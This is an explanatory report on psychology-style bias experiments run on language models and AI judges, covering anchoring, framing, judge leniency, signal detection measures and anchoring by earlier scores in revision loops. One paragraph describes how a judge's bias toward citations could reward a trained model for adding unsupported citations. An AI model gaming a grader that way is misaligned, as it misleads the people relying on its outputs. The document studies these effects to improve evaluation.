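# Psychology experiments on judgment biases in language models and AI judges

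## Judgment biases, AI judges and how both are measured

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that, by a stated norm, should not matter. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in the early 1970s, and experimenters have since documented many such shifts in people. For example, people's estimates move towards a number that someone happened to mention, and their choices change when the same facts are worded differently. Researchers now run these experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting what comes next. They do so partly because developers use language models to grade other models' work, and a biased grader can distort everything that depends on its grades.

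### Why a bias needs a norm

Measuring errors in judgment requires a norm, a standard for what the right answer would have been. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), took their norms mostly from probability theory. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group heard that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining prior odds with new evidence, the odds of "engineer" for any given sketch should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44, times as high in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. The expected ratio between the groups was enough to show an error, even though Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine what either group should have said about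 a particular sketch, since that also depends on how much the sketch sounds like an engineer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a similar experiment on language models. The models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, after a prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by ln 16, about 2.77, between the two prompts. Compared with this benchmark, models trained only to predict text shifted too little, which means they underused the stated percentage, while most models with further training as assistants shifted too much and overused it.

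The choice of norm is open to dispute. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the situations they actually face. In his view, the experimenter's norm is often at fault. The same objection can be raised about tests of language models whenever a cue in the prompt might carry real information.

### The wheel of fortune and the disease problem

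The best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand, also comes from the 1974 article. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects for a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether some quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the quantity by moving up or down from it. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

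The norm here is about as clean as norms get: a spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so it should not move the estimate at all. (Subjects may still suspect that the experimenter is giving them a hint. A few later experimenters who used visibly random sources, such as a die roll, failed to find anchoring.) The size of the effect fits in one number, the anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

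(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Here, each extra point on the wheel moved the median estimate by a bit more than a third of a point.

The index doesn't show what the estimates would have been without an anchor. From 25 and 45 alone, we can't tell whether the low number lowered the estimates, the high number raised them, or both. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) added a calibration group that made estimates without seeing an anchor. They set the other subjects' anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This also makes questions comparable, because the high anchor is at the same percentile whether the question is about a river's length or a city's population.

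Anchoring is also different from inaccuracy. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both medians were far too low, but the bias is the gap between them, which came only from the order of the numbers.

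For framing effects, meaning different answers to logically equivalent descriptions or questions, the standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The respondents were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who answered short questionnaires in class. They read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and that they had to choose between two programs. The first group (152 people) saw the outcomes as lives saved:

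- Program A saves 200 people. 72% chose it.
- Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. 28% chose it.

The second group (155 people) saw the outcomes as deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people die. 22% chose it.
- Under program D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. 78% chose it.

A and C are the same program, and so are B and D, so changing the wording raised support for the gamble from 28% to 78%. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

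Either choice in this experiment is reasonable, since the sure outcome and the gamble have the same expected number of survivors. The norm is only that a preference should not reverse when the description changes. The experiment tested this by comparing two groups that each saw one description, so it did not show that any individual was inconsistent. Testing a single language model for inconsistency is easier, because an experimenter can give it both versions in separate conversations, and its second answer won't be affected by memory of the first.

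Four more biases matter for the experiments on AI judges:

- Acquiescence, familiar from survey research, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.
- Belief bias, which Jonathan Evans studied with syllogisms, is judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable.
- Authority bias, often linked to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, is giving a claim more weight because of its stated source, beyond what the source's reliability warrants.
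- Conformity, the subject of Solomon Asch's group experiments, is moving one's answer towards the stated answers of others.

Some of these biases have a clearer standard of correct judgment than others. Belief bias is fairly easy to score because logic determines whether an argument is valid. Authority and conformity biases are harder to score because a textbook or a large majority is often good evidence and should affect a judgment. An experimenter has to either make the cue uninformative (for example, by inventing the textbook) or work out how much weight it deserves.

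### Language models and AI judges

Most language models go through several rounds of training. The first round produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Given a question, a base model might continue with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains the base model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions.

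Developers usually follow this with training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For some open models, developers have released a copy after each stage, which let Laubrock track changes in judgment from one stage to the next.

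An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts outputs, usually those of other models. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe two common formats. In scoring, the judge sees a question and one response and gives a number. In pairwise choice, it sees two responses and picks the better one. In a third format, the judge only decides whether an output is valid or invalid. Developers use these judgments to compare models on benchmarks and as rewards in training.

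In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested the accept-or-reject format on a realistic task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students, and the same models then judged all of it. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. The judges showed leniency, a tendency to accept outputs, including wrong ones. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

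Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to reject invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

The damage shows up when someone uses such a judge to choose between models. Say that a share *g* of a model's outputs is good, and that the judge accepts a share *h* of good outputs and a share *f* of bad ones. The measured quality is then

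*g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

and the measured gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by (*h* − *f*). With *h* at 0.96 and *f* at 0.75, the multiplier is 0.21. By the human labels, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback was valid, against 86.5% of GPT-4's. A judge with these error rates would report about 95.0% and 93.2%. A difference of almost nine points, which would matter a lot to a school choosing a tutor, shrinks to less than two.

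Judges can also lower scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By the formula above, a model that is right 20% of the time would get a measured accuracy of 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time would get 87%. The judge therefore overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the judge's two error rates on a set of answers with human labels, then solving the formula for the true accuracy.

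This correction works if the judge makes errors at the same rate whichever model it is grading. Jain and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it worked well on their data, where the correction reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points. But a cognitive bias could make the assumption false. A judge that prefers answers with citations will wrongly accept more answers from a model that cites often, so error rates estimated on other models won't apply to that model. The effect could be worse in training, because rewards from this judge would encourage a model to add citations whether or not they support anything.

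### Measuring a bias in a judge

Most experiments on AI judges use the same basic design as the wheel of fortune experiment. The judge sees an item in a control version and a treatment version, which differ only in a cue that should not matter. Ye and colleagues automated this design for 12 kinds of bias. For authority bias, they had a language model invent a book reference and attach it to one of two answers. For conformity (which they call the bandwagon effect), they added a statement to the instructions that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. The changes had to leave the correctness of the answers unchanged, so the verdict should stay the same.

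Their main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same. This report mostly uses the bias score, which is the rate of the bias-consistent answer with the cue minus the rate without it. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the worse answer 20 times. After the experimenter adds a fake citation to the worse answer in each pair, 20 verdicts switch to it and 5 switch away from it, for a new total of 35. The robustness rate is 75% and the bias score is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. The 5 switches away are probably noise, since many models give somewhat different answers when they run twice on the same prompt. Such noise cancels out in the bias score, but all of it counts as bias in the robustness rate. For the disease problem, the bias score is 0.78 − 0.28 = 0.50.

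A judge can be accurate and still have a high bias score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore reports accuracy and bias separately, measuring accuracy on the unaltered items. Even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a model from early 2025), remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long known that a difference between two rates depends on the starting rate as well as on the strength of the cue. Suppose a cue makes a judge more willing to accept answers. If the judge used to accept half of them, it might now accept 69%, which gives a bias score of 0.19. A cue with the same underlying strength would raise the rate of a judge that already accepted 95% to only about 98%, a score of 0.03.

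Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for experiments on perception, offers a way around this. It treats each judgment as a comparison between an inner quantity, such as how good an answer seems, and a threshold. Good answers seem better on average than bad ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point where the distributions cross. Both come from the hit rate (the share of good items that the judge accepts) and the false alarm rate (the share of bad items that it accepts):

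*d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so *d'* is 2.0 and *c* is −0.5. A *d'* of 0 means that the judge cannot tell good from bad, and a negative *c* means that it is biased towards answering yes.

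For a judge of student feedback at the edge of the typical range, with a hit rate of 0.96 and a false alarm rate of 0.75, the formulas give a *d'* of about 1.08 and a *c* of −1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, rejecting 53.5% of it, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Its *d'* is about 1.07 and its *c* is about −0.45. So Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have been stricter than the typical judge but hardly any better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

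The same distinction matters for cues, and an experimenter needs to put a cue on both good and bad items to find out whether it changes *d'* or *c*. Take a judge with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, which gives a *d'* of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Suppose that attaching fake citations to the bad answers only raises the false alarm rate to 0.35. *d'* falls to 1.23, as if the judge had become worse at telling good answers from bad. But if the good answers had also carried fake citations, and these had worked equally well there, the hit rate would have risen to about 0.90. *d'* would have stayed at 1.68 and only *c* would have changed.

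Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did something similar for refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. An unsafe request counted as the signal and a refusal as a yes. On average, *c* was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for every model. Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently. Prompt type explained about 8% of the variance in *d'* that other factors left unexplained, compared with 29% for *c*. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open models. Refusing a request is also different from grading an answer, but the finding makes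 it plausible that many cues in a judge's prompt shift its threshold and leave its sensitivity mostly unchanged.

A hit rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z value, which is a real problem for judges this lenient. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. A more serious problem is that *d'* is independent of the threshold only if the two distributions are normal and equally wide. Checking this requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than a plain yes or no. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) did so for three models across 168,000 trials of factual questions, using a measure that equals 1 when the widths match. It was between 0.77 and 0.87 for the base model and between 0.52 and 0.63 for the instruction-tuned ones. Small differences in *d'* between judges with very different thresholds therefore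 don't mean much, particularly in comparisons of models before and after tuning.

Graded answers can also show whether a judge that almost always gives the same verdict can still tell items apart. In pilot work for his study of AI-written text, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. All four nearly always answered "person", and none labeled more than 16% of the AI messages correctly under any of five prompts. He also asked for confidence ratings and calculated how often a random AI message ranked as more AI-like than a random human one, where guessing would give 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was between 69% and 90%, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold for answering "AI" would have made it a decent judge. For GPT-5.4-mini it was between 20% and 34%, which means the model tended to rank human messages as more AI-like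 than AI ones, and changing the threshold could not have fixed that.

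## Classic bias tests given to language models

The simplest way to test a language model for a cognitive bias is to take a problem from a psychology paper, give it to the model as an ordinary question and compare its answer with people's usual answers. Researchers began doing this in earnest with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a test can show that a model responds to a cue. It's harder to tell whether the model reasoned its way to the answer, because its training text may have contained both the problem and the psychologists' explanation of it.

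### Textbook problems and GPT-3

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the model 12 short written problems. The Linda problem describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of them asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. However, GPT-3 solved Wason's card selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong.

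GPT-3 answered six of the 12 problems correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all 12 answers as human-like. They counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake, so a model that made no mistakes would also have scored 12 out of 12.

Small changes to the problems led to much stranger answers. GPT-3 picked the right cards in Wason's task, A and 7, when the cards came in the order A, K, 4, 7, but it picked A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K. In a problem about a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, it gave a 20% probability that the cab in an accident was black. Answers like these suggest that GPT-3 relied at least partly on resemblance to familiar text, and Binz and Schulz warned that the problems might have been in its training data. They also gave GPT-3 the pairs of gambles behind prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice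 under risk, and it showed three of the six human biases, including a framing effect.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, drew on psychology mainly for ideas about how to find errors in code. They placed an irrelevant function before a programming problem and gave both to Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the function's last line, which Codex copied into 81% of its answers on average. Framing effects inspired the test, but the result is closer to distraction, because the prompts with and without the function aren't equivalent descriptions of one choice.

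Their anchoring test on GPT-3 stayed closer to the original experiment. It used 14 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study, with anchors 20% or 50% above and below the true value. Of the 28 prompts with 50% anchors, 12 moved GPT-3's estimate towards the anchor, 3 moved it away and 4 left it unchanged. The other 9 produced gibberish. It is hard to call this human-like anchoring because the new estimate often equaled the anchor exactly, which looks more like copying than insufficient adjustment. The prompt also stated the anchor as a fact, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles. Someone who had guessed 800 miles should raise their estimate after reading that, but should ignore a number from a wheel of fortune.

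GPT-3 also reproduced the result of the disease problem at the original probability of 1/3, choosing the gamble far more often when the prompt described deaths rather than lives saved. At higher probabilities, it consistently chose the gamble under both descriptions.

### Which errors went away in later models

Some of these errors became rarer as models improved. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* covers 150 problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. One problem describes a colony that keeps doubling in size and fills its space in 60 days, and asks when it was half that size. The correct answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting. Early and small models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the tempting error. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot". Larger models began to make the tempting errors, which then disappeared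 in ChatGPT. Making a human mistake was therefore a sign of progress at first, because a model has to understand a question to some extent before the question can mislead it.

Yax and colleagues saw a similar change when they compared several GPT models with people in 2024. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results: the earlier models often gave the same intuitive wrong answers as people, while GPT-4 was generally more accurate and less prone to errors like the one in the Linda problem. Later models may reason better, or they may have read more explanations of these particular problems. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes this question as unresolved, and giving models the same famous problems again won't resolve it.

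Anchoring has been more persistent. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, put 62 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that biased hints in the prompt swayed the answers. Anchoring may differ from the Linda problem because a model can learn the right answer to a famous puzzle, but an estimation question can be about any quantity, including many the model knows little about. Consistent with this, Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that Llama and Qwen models moved less towards an anchor when they were confident in their answer, whether or not the answer was right.

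### Thirty thousand generated tests

When a model is tested on only a dozen famous problems, chance can strongly affect the results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built a much larger set of tests about decisions by managers. They chose 30 biases from a list of 188, mostly by how often management publications mention them. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template, both with gaps. GPT-4o then filled the gaps to fit 200 scenarios, such as a marketing manager launching a new service package. With five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, the set contains 30,000 tests.

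The anchoring test for the marketing manager works like this:

- In the control version, the model reads that it is a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting the package on social media. It chooses a level from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.
- The treatment version is the same, except that a question comes first: does the manager intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?

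The program drew the number 87 at random. The model answered the two versions in separate calls and could reason freely before choosing an option. Malberg and colleagues manually checked 300 tests and found three with flaws that could have affected the logic.

They scored all 30 biases with one formula, which compares how far the two answers are from a reference value:

score = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) / max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

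Here *a*₁ is the control answer, *a*₂ is the treatment answer, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the reference values, and *k* is 1 or −1 depending on which direction counts as biased. If the anchor of 87 is the reference value for both answers, a model whose answer moves from 40% to 60% starts 47 points away and ends 27 away, so it scores (47 − 27)/47, or about 0.43. A model whose answer moves from 70% to 80% scores (17 − 7)/17, or about 0.59, even though its answer moved only half as far. The score therefore can't be compared with an anchoring index.

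Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, including a baseline that answered at random. Without the baseline, the anchoring average is 0.41. Most models had similar framing scores, between 0.35 and 0.53. Scores for the bandwagon effect, a form of conformity, varied much more, from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An average over models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. On two biases, the models on average showed a strong bias in the opposite direction from people. One was status quo bias, where people prefer to leave things as they are and the models preferred change.

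Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and a model's size or general ability. On anchoring, GPT-4o scored 0.60 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.35, but Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored highest at 0.67. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had low scores on most of the biases with the highest average scores. Its low scores probably don't reflect good judgment, since it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

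Because GPT-4o wrote new details for every test, a model can't have memorized these exact questions. Its training data may still include many descriptions of the experiments behind the templates. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also reduces the problem of memorization, by using alternative questions and anchor pairs for the original anchoring experiment. The anchoring effects in the six open models it tested were still mostly positive, though their size varied a lot. So memorized answers probably don't account for all of the anchoring in language models.

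Gigerenzer's objection to the experimenter's norm is a bigger concern. The anchor was random, but nothing in the question indicated that. A colleague who asks whether you intend to spend more than 87% of a budget on something probably considers 87% plausible, so it may be reasonable to give the number some weight. The score still shows that an unexplained number in the question changes the decision, which a company using the model for budgets would want to know whether or not the change counts as a bias.

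### Adding a conversation

People usually talk to a chatbot for a while before asking it to decide something. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine of the biases in Malberg and colleagues' set under three conditions. The test came alone, after a neutral user message, or after a user message that displayed one of the nine biases. A language model wrote the messages, and three other models checked that each biased message showed the intended bias. Pairing each of the nine tested biases with each of the nine biases in the messages, at 300 scenarios per pair, gave 24,300 cases.

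The table shows the average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
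| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

A biased message raised the score above the no-message level in six of the eight models, but a neutral message raised it in seven, usually by more. The increase after a biased message therefore isn't evidence on its own that users pass their biases on to models. A user who showed a specific bias, such as anchoring, also didn't make the model more prone to that bias in particular. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message triggers caution the models learned in alignment training. This is a guess, because all eight models were instruction-tuned and there were no untuned versions to compare them with.

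Ignoring the sign can also make random answers look biased. A model that picked at random from the 11 percentage options would average 0 on the simplest signed version of the score, (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂), because its errors would cancel out, but about 0.54 with the signs removed. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 0.350 to 0.436 in conversation could therefore mean that it became more biased, or only that its answers became less consistent.

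### Other languages and newer models

Nearly all of these tests were in English. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian, using 1,521 answers from the models and 507 from people. The tasks tested for confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes) and the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). The models did better than people on a task that required deduction from a rule, but made errors resembling human ones on tasks that invite mental shortcuts. The results varied by language and model, with no uniform pattern.

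These differences may arise partly because translation can make a problem easier or harder. A model's training data also probably includes far more discussion of the classic experiments in English than in Hebrew, so a translated problem may be a better test of what the model can do without a memorized answer. Whatever the cause, a bias score from English prompts isn't a reliable estimate for a product that people use in another language.

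Bessis and colleagues tested whether the order of evidence affects more recent models, using six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each model read the incriminating and exonerating evidence in one order or the other, then rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. GPT-4o showed a robust order effect, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, showed a similar but weaker one. This is a good test of whether the newer model is less biased, because both models judged the same cases and order alone shouldn't affect the rating. But it covers only one kind of bias in one family of models.

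*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tests two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a business problem where someone suggests a price. The experiment varies the suggested number separately from the authority of the person suggesting it, which most anchoring tests don't do. It also varies whether the suggestion comes before or after the model's first recommendation, and this timing made a practical difference.

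### One experiment in 2,430 versions

All of these researchers had to choose a wording, a set of questions and a way of presenting the cue. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, examined how much such choices matter by running an anchoring experiment in every combination of:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing)
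- three distances for the anchor (high, medium or low)
- three ways of delivering the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the text or as an incidental number)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or drop them)

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from below 0, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, meaning they moved further than the anchors did. Vaccaro puts the usual human range at 0.3 to 0.6. Depending on which versions a researcher reported, they could conclude from the same experiment that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or move away from the anchor.

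Suppose a model has learned that 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 28%, are African countries. It answers 28% after an anchor of 10 and again after an anchor of 65, so its anchoring index is 0. The same model is then asked what percentage of households in some small town own a piano. It doesn't know, so it repeats whichever number the prompt mentioned and gets an index of 1. The model would seem immune to anchoring in a test that used only the first question, but extremely biased in a test that used only the second.

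Testing several models doesn't necessarily help. With nine models and hundreds of versions of each, a researcher could find three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring in some version, then present this as evidence that the effect is general. Nobody reading the paper would know about the versions that came out differently. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to register their models, prompts and analyses before collecting data, and to disclose their pilot tests. Some economists see little point in this when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's answer is that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works. That seems right to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

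## Earlier scores and verdicts as anchors for AI judges

An AI judge's prompt often contains the score from an earlier round of judging, an anchor that nobody put there as a test. Many developers run a loop in which one model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and an answer below the pass mark goes back for revision. If the software keeps a record of each round, the judge sees the old score when it grades the new version. Developers usually assume that the new grade is a fresh assessment.

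Early studies suggested that this assumption is wrong. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test in which a model rates a batch of documents for relevance to a search. The last documents are always moderately relevant, but the earlier ones are either irrelevant or highly relevant. *Anchors in the Machine* cites this work as showing that earlier relevance scores influence later ones. In *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o combined several peer reviews into one recommendation. The first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 in the model's decisions, compared with 0.193 in those of human committees. But reviews contain real information about a paper, so these weights don't show how an uninformative score would affect a judge.

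### A random earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this by making up the earlier scores. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They asked it for competent but not exceptional work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then graded these fixed texts from 0 to 5 against a rubric, with 4.0 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

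- No metadata: the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision note: the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- Earlier score: the prompt said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score.

A program drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, regardless of the answer's quality. The score was always below the pass mark because accepted answers aren't resubmitted in a real revision loop. Each judge graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). Of the 8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

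The total effect is the mean grade with an earlier score minus the mean grade with no metadata. It splits into two parts:

*μ*(score) − *μ*(none) = [*μ*(note) − *μ*(none)] + [*μ*(score) − *μ*(note)]

The first part is the effect of calling the answer a revision. The second part can't be attributed to the prior score alone, because the third condition also added an attempt number and changed the layout of the metadata. A judge might grade an answer more harshly just because it is a fourth attempt. To isolate the effect of the prior score, the experiment would have needed another prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score.

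The table shows the total effect on the grade, with 95% intervals, and the change in the share of grades at or above the pass mark.

| Judge | Change in grade | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
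| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades on average, though the effect on Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter much. The bias didn't follow model size. Among the three Llama models, only the smallest had a substantial shift. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, probably the judges here that a company would be most likely to pay for, had the largest shifts in points. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, because grading the same text thousands of times doesn't show how a judge would treat other texts.

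A small change in a grade can move it across the pass mark, while a large change may not. Gemma 2 9B's grades fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, presumably because many of its grades were close to the pass mark of 4.0. In a revision loop where each grade goes into the next prompt, a low score could keep a good answer from ever being accepted, because each low grade lowers the next.

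The effect was weakest for code review, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summarization and 0.34 for factual questions. This may be because code gives a judge more definite things to check, but the experiment had only five code reviews and the judges differed a lot on them.

The result doesn't seem to come from the texts being fairly good, which left some grades near 5 with more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average grade between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata. Grades fell in 50 of them, and the average change over all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The study had no high anchors and no bad answers, so it can't show whether a high earlier score would have raised grades or whether judges got worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

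### The size of the score and its mere presence

If an earlier score works like the number on the wheel of fortune, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a creative writing text they chose because it showed a large effect. The average grade was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. So on this text, about a third of the drop came from calling the answer a revision.

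Kapetanovic and colleagues also extracted the probability GPT-4.1 gave each possible first digit of its grade. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. With an earlier score, "4" had almost 100%, practically regardless of whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response because adding the metadata changed the grade, but the value of the score hardly affected it. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The two larger Llama models barely reacted to the metadata, so the value's lack of effect on their grades isn't evidence of a threshold.

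The value of the prior score can still matter. This probe would have missed a change from 4.2 to 4.5 because both grades start with the same digit. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point of prior score. That slope measures the same thing as an anchoring index, and it isn't far below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. At this rate, an answer with a prior score of 1.0 would get a grade almost 0.8 points lower than the identical answer with a prior score of 3.9.

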